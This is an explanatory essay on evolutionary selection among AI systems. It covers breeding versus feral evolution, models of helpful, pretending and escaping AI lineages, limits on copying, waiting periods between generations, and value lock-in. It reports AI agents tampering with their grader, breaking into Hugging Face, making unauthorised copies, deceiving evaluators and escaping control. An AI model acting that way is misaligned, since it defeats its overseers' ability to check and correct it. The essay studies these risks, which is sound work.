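The best argument against relying on breeders in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) is probably that breeders can test only outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. If its developer tests it on 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give it a billion tasks, it will fail about 10,000 times. A dog with a one-in-100,000 chance of biting would not cause this problem, because a single dog has far fewer than a billion opportunities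 to bite.

### A major transition, or a merger

Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might replace or dominate humans in a new "major transition" in evolution. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith coined the term for rare changes in how life is organised or how it passes on information. Examples include genes joining into chromosomes and single cells joining into multicellular organisms. According to Open Forum, there have been seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

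The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg apply the same theory to a different outcome, in which humans and AI become parts of a single evolutionary individual. Their model is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes combined. Descendants of one of them survive inside our cells as mitochondria, which supply energy and can no longer live alone. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a union in AI's social influence, feedback between people and AI, and people's growing dependence on AI.

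Hochberg does not consider such a merger necessarily threatening. In heise online's *Research*, Hochberg explains that participants in earlier transitions often lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of organisation, such as insect societies. In Szathmáry's version people lose to a competitor, while in Rainey and Hochberg's they become part of something larger. A person might object to the second outcome as well as the first, since a cell in a body has no independent life.

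Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored from changes that also produce a new, higher-level unit of selection. Dependence alone would not make a person and an AI a new individual. For selection to act on them as one unit, they would have to reproduce together, as they might if parents passed the contents of their AI devices to their children.

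Mitochondria meet this condition because a mother passes them on in her eggs, so they spread only if she has children. Today's chatbots don't meet it, because a child does not inherit a parent's chatbot, millions of unrelated people use the same model, and its developer replaces it every year or two. A model can therefore spread without improving its users' chances of having children, and its spread does not depend on any particular family. So far, people and AI are much more like trading partners than one organism, though they may depend on each other more each year.

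### When selection would favour helping people

Lo and Zhao asked what would make selection favour AI that benefits people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion to their model of inherited learning, assumes that each AI instance can either use a share $c$ of its resources to provide a service to people or use all of them to replicate. If the service makes people richer and they then support every AI system equally, the systems that don't help gain just as much and keep all their resources for replicating. Selection favours helping only if people direct some of the benefit back to the systems that helped.

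The simplest way is to reward them. Suppose that people reward a helpful instance with probability $s$ and a self-serving one with probability $1-s$, and that the reward adds a fraction $B$ to an instance's normal growth. Selection then favours a lineage that always helps if

$$(2s-1)B\ge c$$

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. If helping puts an instance at a 10% disadvantage and people reward the right instances 90% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough. An ordinary market in which customers can recognise good service might meet the condition, which supports Cowen's view.

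Selection can also favour some helping without such rewards. All copies of a model may fail together, for instance because of a fault in their shared weights or a power shortage, and people may then choose to restore the ones that have been helpful. For a lineage, helping works like insurance. It costs a little in normal times but saves part of the lineage in a disaster. If disasters strike with probability $p$ in each generation, the share of helpful actions that makes a lineage grow fastest is

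$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{(1-p)h}{2s-1}$$

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. Here $h$ is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The subtractions reflect mistaken help for self-serving instances and the lineage's own ability to recover. The following shares come from this formula, for a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% cost of helping.

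| How often people restore the right instances | Helpful share if AI cannot restore itself | Helpful share if its ability is a tenth of people's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

With these figures, people must choose correctly more than about 85% of the time for selection to favour any helping. Once the AI's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's, selection doesn't favour helping even if people always choose correctly.

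The formula assumes that the copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others do not, but copies of one model often behave alike. If all of them made the same choice in each generation, selection would favour either always helping or never helping. By the same equations, always helping would win only if people restored the right instances more than 99.4% of the time. Insurance is therefore a weak reason to expect helpful AI, and regular rewards for good service are a much stronger one.

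Selection could also undermine the conditions that favour helping. If a lineage finds a way to restore itself that takes fewer resources than helping people in return for restoration, it will stop helping them for that reason. As AI systems multiply, people may be unable to restore them all, so each system can expect less help. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, and people can benefit from the results without checking. If everyone benefits equally, those who check do worse than those who don't, so checking dies out.

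AI systems that sometimes help people may still not help enough for people to survive. In one set of simulations, people needed at least 32% of AI actions to be helpful. Growth in the human population favoured more helping, because more people could restore more AI systems, but growth in the number of AI systems also increased the harm from unhelpful ones. Helping increased fast enough to outweigh this harm within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in when disasters struck. Lo and Zhao chose the effects of AI on human population growth for illustration, so the 52% is not a forecast. The runs show how much the outcome could depend on luck when neither population starts with a decisive advantage.

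### When people punish the wrong systems

People can also limit the spread of AI systems that they judge to be self-serving. In another version of the model, without disasters or rewards, a lineage can respond by remaining self-serving, helping, pretending to help, or escaping into computers that people do not control. The table shows each type's growth when people misjudge one instance in ten, as a share of its growth without penalties or other burdens.

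| Type | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Helpful | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Pretends to help | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escapes | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

In this example, selection favours systems that really help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty leaves selfish systems with an advantage, and a much stronger one falls on too many helpful systems by mistake, while systems that only pretend to help avoid it entirely. If people never misjudged the helpful and openly self-serving types, any penalty above 10% would work.

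Pretending reduces growth by 15%, compared with 10% for helping, and the result depends on this difference. If pretending reduced growth less than helping did, no penalty would make helpful systems the fittest.

Helpful behaviour may also disappear after control ends. If people then restore all systems equally, and helping reduces a system's successors by 5% per generation, the ratio of helpful to self-serving systems would typically fall to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or 25 years at two generations a year.

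### Who controls reproduction, and what they can see

All the parties agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how close AI is to that situation and how much protection human control provides in the meantime. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues would add that control is of limited use if people cannot see what they are selecting.

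At present, people make nearly all decisions about reproduction. Even the many modified models on Hugging Face exist because someone decided to make them. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. These systems could reproduce, but evolution would also require heritable differences between the copies and a continuing supply of computers to run on. Most computer viruses, for example, spread as exact copies without evolving.

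An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 also weakens the claim that AI is fully domesticated. The company had placed about 1,200 AI agents in isolated computing environments to test their cybersecurity skills. According to Brennan and colleagues, the agents found a software registry they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents then helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some agents refused to take part or helped others with no benefit to themselves.

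None of this establishes that selection produced the agents' behaviour. A feral AI would need skills similar to those used in breaking into a company's systems to run copies of itself on other people's computers, but breaking in isn't itself reproduction. It is hard to say at what point such a system would have left human control. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be difficult to apply until researchers can measure it.

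If AI systems went feral, efforts to remove them could leave survivors that are harder to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest, because computer viruses and security software have competed for decades without a catastrophe. That comparison is less reassuring if feral systems can plan, but defenders would still start with far more computing power, and well-behaved AI systems could help them find the feral ones.

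The evidence about what developers can see is mixed. OpenAI acted like a careful breeder when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it encouraged its models' goblin habit without meaning to. This resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Developers may also miss preferences that models pass on through subliminal learning, and they cannot easily tell self-preservation from role-playing in tests.

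In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that deception helps AI models to spread. Boudry argues that a deceptive moth leaves more offspring if its disguise works, whereas a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives someone. That is true of most single conversations, but may not be true of the tests developers use to decide which models to release. Boudry also notes that developers retrain models when they find deception, though this does not address deception they miss.

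Selection will neither favour nor remove a hidden trait that has no effect on test scores, sales or anything else that developers reward. Hendrycks's prediction holds only if self-serving systems do better by the measures people use, and Boudry and Friederich's reply holds only if those systems do worse. Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar models with and without a self-serving tendency, then asking developers and customers to choose among them without knowing which is which. If they chose the self-serving models more often, breeding would be producing selfish AI even though people controlled every step of reproduction.

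## Whether selection can be directed or stopped

People who want to direct selection among AI systems can control which systems reproduce, change what earns a system more resources, or reduce competition between the companies and countries that build them. Nearly every proposal has drawbacks for whoever adopts it, so a developer that acts alone may fall behind its rivals. This problem has led to the more radical idea that only a single global authority could control selection in the long run.

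### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication, treating modified versions of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception no longer gives an advantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* prioritizes control of reproduction and calls for that control to be central, human, and "absolute and complete". Partial control would select most strongly for traits that help a system escape it. A system would not need to be very intelligent to escape, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the animals it infects.

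Imperfect control can stop an escaped system from spreading for a time, but may eventually fail. Suppose each escaped copy tries to make 50 more, and defenders stop 99% of those attempts. Each copy then leaves half a successor on average, so the line dies out, typically after each escape has produced about one further copy in total. A variant that evades defenders well enough that they stop only 97% of its attempts would leave 1.5 successors on average and spread. If one new copy in a thousand is such a variant and there are 100 escapes a year, a variant will appear about every ten years.

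Complete control would be difficult because anyone can now modify a published model. A central authority would have to approve or forbid the work behind well over a million models on Hugging Face, and it could not recall the weights that people have already downloaded.

Rana and Singh suggest reserving strict controls for systems that could evolve by themselves. An assessor would check whether a system can start new copies, modify itself, preserve changes and reach outside resources such as cloud computers, and whether it could face selection. Developers of high-impact systems would keep lineage records covering instructions, memories, adapters and merges, and could revoke any variant. This would be less burdensome than controlling all copying, but the records could miss traits passed on through text, and an escaped system would not keep records.

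Müller and colleagues defend early regulation with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. They would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This does not determine which measures are cost-effective. *Instrumental succession* recommends allowing AI systems to improve themselves with people involved, avoiding unnecessary barriers to their capabilities, and regulating the behaviour of companies and states as well as AI.

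### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause in AI development but proposes a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and that the delay could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

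A waiting period lengthens each generation. If a lineage normally produced a new model every 90 days and all work stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would cut the pace from about four generations a year to 2.4. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain.

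In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all work stopped during each wait, that would add only 84 days.

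Waiting slows selection without changing its direction, unless the company uses the time to find and reject bad models. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. Evaluators who run 5,000 tasks a day have a 50% chance of seeing a failure within 14 days and a 95% chance within 60. With enough computers, they could run the same tests in a day, so a long wait is most useful for work that people have to do themselves.

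Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. A new model could still write safety training data and pass its traits to a successor that way. A company that waits alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. The scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive called for the race to slow down. A law that delayed every company equally would do little to change who was ahead.

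### What earns a system more resources

Harris's theorems about locked copies lead to two pieces of advice about fitness. Rewards should have an upper limit, and they should depend on well-defined computational tasks instead of people's opinions. Without a limit, a program with an enormous reward could fill the population with failed successors. With a limit, however, selection would no longer favour improvements beyond it, and a company might find that hard to accept if customers would pay more for a better model.

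Objective tasks remove the advantage of deceiving human judges. Harris accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the tasks, and some might deceive an automatic test. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose software changed how its engines ran during emissions tests so that the cars polluted less than they did on the road.

An accurate, objective measurement can also reward the wrong thing. In an anecdote that Hendrycks retells, the British government in Delhi wanted fewer cobras and paid for dead ones, so people bred cobras to kill for the money. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before.

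Some aims are hard to measure. Hendrycks worries that very helpful AI systems could leave people unable to manage without them, and that artificial companions could replace human relationships. Testing the AI alone would not detect either problem. Researchers would have to follow its users for years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

The Price equation shows how selection can reduce a desirable trait that nobody measures. Suppose three equally common models receive resources in proportion to the programming tests they pass, and their successors are identical to them. If the models that pass more tests are less willing to admit mistakes, the average willingness to admit mistakes will fall in the next generation.

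| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average before selection | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Willingness to admit mistakes | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Candour falls even though nobody selected against it. If it had been unrelated to test results, its average would have stayed at 5.

A developer that ranked models only by completed tasks would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved for its conduct. One compromise is to rank systems by their performance on objective tasks and let human judges reject any that behave badly. A system would then gain nothing from impressing the judges more than it needs to pass, but selection would still favour systems that deceive the judges when honesty would get them rejected.

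In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao recommend that developers test AI-made improvements against broader measures of safety and real-world results before keeping them, rather than rely on the systems' own assessments. This separates the standard that shapes a lineage from the one that decides whether it survives. If two tests each miss a tenth of all faults, one fault in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, compared with one in ten when they miss the same faults.

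It is hard to keep the second test independent of training. Once a developer retrains its models to pass it, the test has become part of training, and somebody has to devise another. Lo and Zhao would limit AI systems' search for improvements, or suspend self-improvement, if evaluators could not keep up, though this would also delay useful improvements.

### Competition between developers

Hendrycks proposes changes to AI systems and institutions, and expects each change to have weaknesses. Several imperfect protections could still work well together if they fail in different ways, as masks and vaccines do in a pandemic.

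One proposal for AI design is a "moral parliament", in which a system simulates delegates for different ethical theories and follows the result of their bargaining. If people thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be correct, it would get 40% of the delegates. Another proposal is an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. Both act on transmission, because developers can build them into every new model regardless of its predecessors. But a conscience that blocks profitable actions makes a system less competitive, so rival developers may leave it out. A system might also mistake a harmful plan for a safe one, and requiring it to be honest would not reveal the danger.

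Hendrycks also suggests helping AI systems form a "Leviathan", a coalition that stops any one of them from dominating the rest. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that human groups often unite against would-be tyrants. A coalition would make seizing power less rewarding, but it would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined. It also requires AI systems to cooperate, and cooperation could help them act against people, as it helped OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face.

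Regulation reduces the advantage of taking risks by applying the same rules to every competitor. Hendrycks cites aviation as a model, where US regulators approve new aircraft before they enter service and deaths in commercial flights have fallen by 95% in 20 years. Requiring approval for AI would delay useful systems, and a country outside the rules could still build dangerous ones. A government that expects certain defeat in a war unless it gives AI weapons more autonomy may reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing control to avoid that defeat. An arms agreement therefore has to convince each side that the other is also holding back.

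Hendrycks also recommends withholding rights from AI systems for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread. Withholding rights could do great wrong if some systems can suffer, so Hendrycks advises against building such systems.

Amodei hopes that competition can spread good practice too. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and Amodei reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is horizontal transmission between companies. It probably works best for practices that cost a company less than the value of the employees they attract.

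### Bostrom's argument for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate what people value even if nobody wanted it to. Play, art and conversation take time and energy, but they may have survived partly because they helped our ancestors win mates and allies. Future digital minds might find more efficient ways to get the same benefits, and minds that devoted all their time and energy to work and reproduction could then outcompete the rest. Bostrom even imagines a complex, productive society in which nobody is conscious.

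A government could counteract this by taxing minds that lack the valued traits and subsidising those that have them. But if the policy slowed growth and covered only part of the world, the population outside it would eventually become the majority. Bostrom concludes that lasting control would need a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its power. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement.

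Suppose an agreement covers 99% of AI systems, and the number of systems outside it grows 1% faster per generation than the number inside. The outside systems will make up half the population after about 460 generations, or 115 years at four generations a year. A small gap in coverage therefore matters over long periods, although people would have decades to notice it and respond.

A coalition might therefore succeed without covering everyone. If its members refused to sell advanced chips to outsiders and this slowed the outsiders' growth by 2%, the outsiders' share would shrink. Bostrom could call such a coalition a singleton if its enforcement were strong enough, so this reply is partly about how much central power "singleton" implies. The coalition would still have to stay together and keep control of the chips, possibly for centuries.

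Carl Shulman argues in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) that patient minds that value happiness need not fall behind, because they can compete as hard as anyone now and enjoy the results later. This weakens Bostrom's assumption that valued traits put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. The argument is less convincing for safety, because developers must take precautions before an accident. It also fails if competition never eases enough for anyone to enjoy the results.

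The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), worries more about the authority itself. Free countries have set an example that undermined totalitarian governments elsewhere, and under a totalitarian world government there would be no free countries to do this. On this view, a singleton could protect human values from competition but leave nobody able to correct its mistakes.

### How one lineage's values could become permanent

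If an authority stopped selection among AI lineages, whichever lineage was dominant at the time could stay dominant, along with its values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this kind of outcome, where one set of values persists for an extremely long time, value lock-in. Hendrycks points out that advanced AI built in the 1960s would have reflected the racism and sexism of the period. Today's values probably have serious faults too, and a repressive government could deliberately build its values into AI.

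Stopping selection removes only one of the two sources of change in the Price equation. Values can still change in transmission, as they do when one generation of human leaders replaces another. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how advanced AI could prevent this second kind of change too. An institution could store an exact digital record of its goals and use AI systems that don't age to interpret and enforce them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could competently pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

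Digital storage makes this possible because an institution can compare copies to correct errors. Suppose it keeps three copies of a record, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong by the next check. If it accepts the value found in at least two copies, the chance of an error in that digit falls to about three in a million. More copies would lower it further.

A model whose weights are preserved may still behave differently in new situations, and today's developers change their models far too often for lock-in to occur. Lock-in would require an institution that wanted to prevent change, had systems that reliably followed its goals, and was powerful enough to resist outsiders.

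A moral parliament, in which delegates represent different moral theories, could reduce the danger of committing AI to one theory, but whoever set each theory's share of delegates could lock in those shares instead. MacAskill recommends keeping many options open and allowing societies to experiment. For AI, this might mean keeping several model lineages in use. Storing retired models would also preserve alternatives, but only if whoever held power allowed people to run them.

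### What makes an early lead last

A lineage can also become dominant without anyone stopping selection, just because it was ahead early. Suppose two equally fit lineages start with one model each, and each new model descends from a randomly chosen earlier one. Their shares eventually settle, and the first lineage's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If each starts with 50 models, the final share will usually be within ten percentage points of a half. The first few descendants therefore affect the final shares much more than later ones do, as long as developers keep using old models as parents.

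The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how customers can make an early lead permanent. Suppose half the customers value model A at 2 units more than model B, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each customer makes the chosen model worth 0.1 units more to everyone who comes later, perhaps because more software works with it. Once either model leads by 21 customers, every later customer chooses it. Reaching that lead takes 441 customers on average, and which model gets there first depends on chance.

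The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that it survived because typists had learned it and employers bought machines to suit them. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak, and that companies could have profited from switching if the gains had been large. An early lead can therefore protect a slightly worse product more easily than a much worse one.

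An AI developer's early lead can last if revenue from the leading model pays for better successors, or if customers build software that works only with that model. The lead fades more easily if rivals can distil the model's skills, or if a new lineage has an ability that the leading model cannot gain by retraining. New founders can also dilute the lead, as they diluted Donut's.

Regulators could weaken lock-in by making it easier to move software and data between models. If this halved the benefit customers get from choosing the same model as earlier customers in Arthur's example, a model would need a lead of 41 customers before every new customer chose it, which would take 1,681 customers on average. If customers got the same benefit whichever model earlier customers had chosen, neither model would ever lock the other out.
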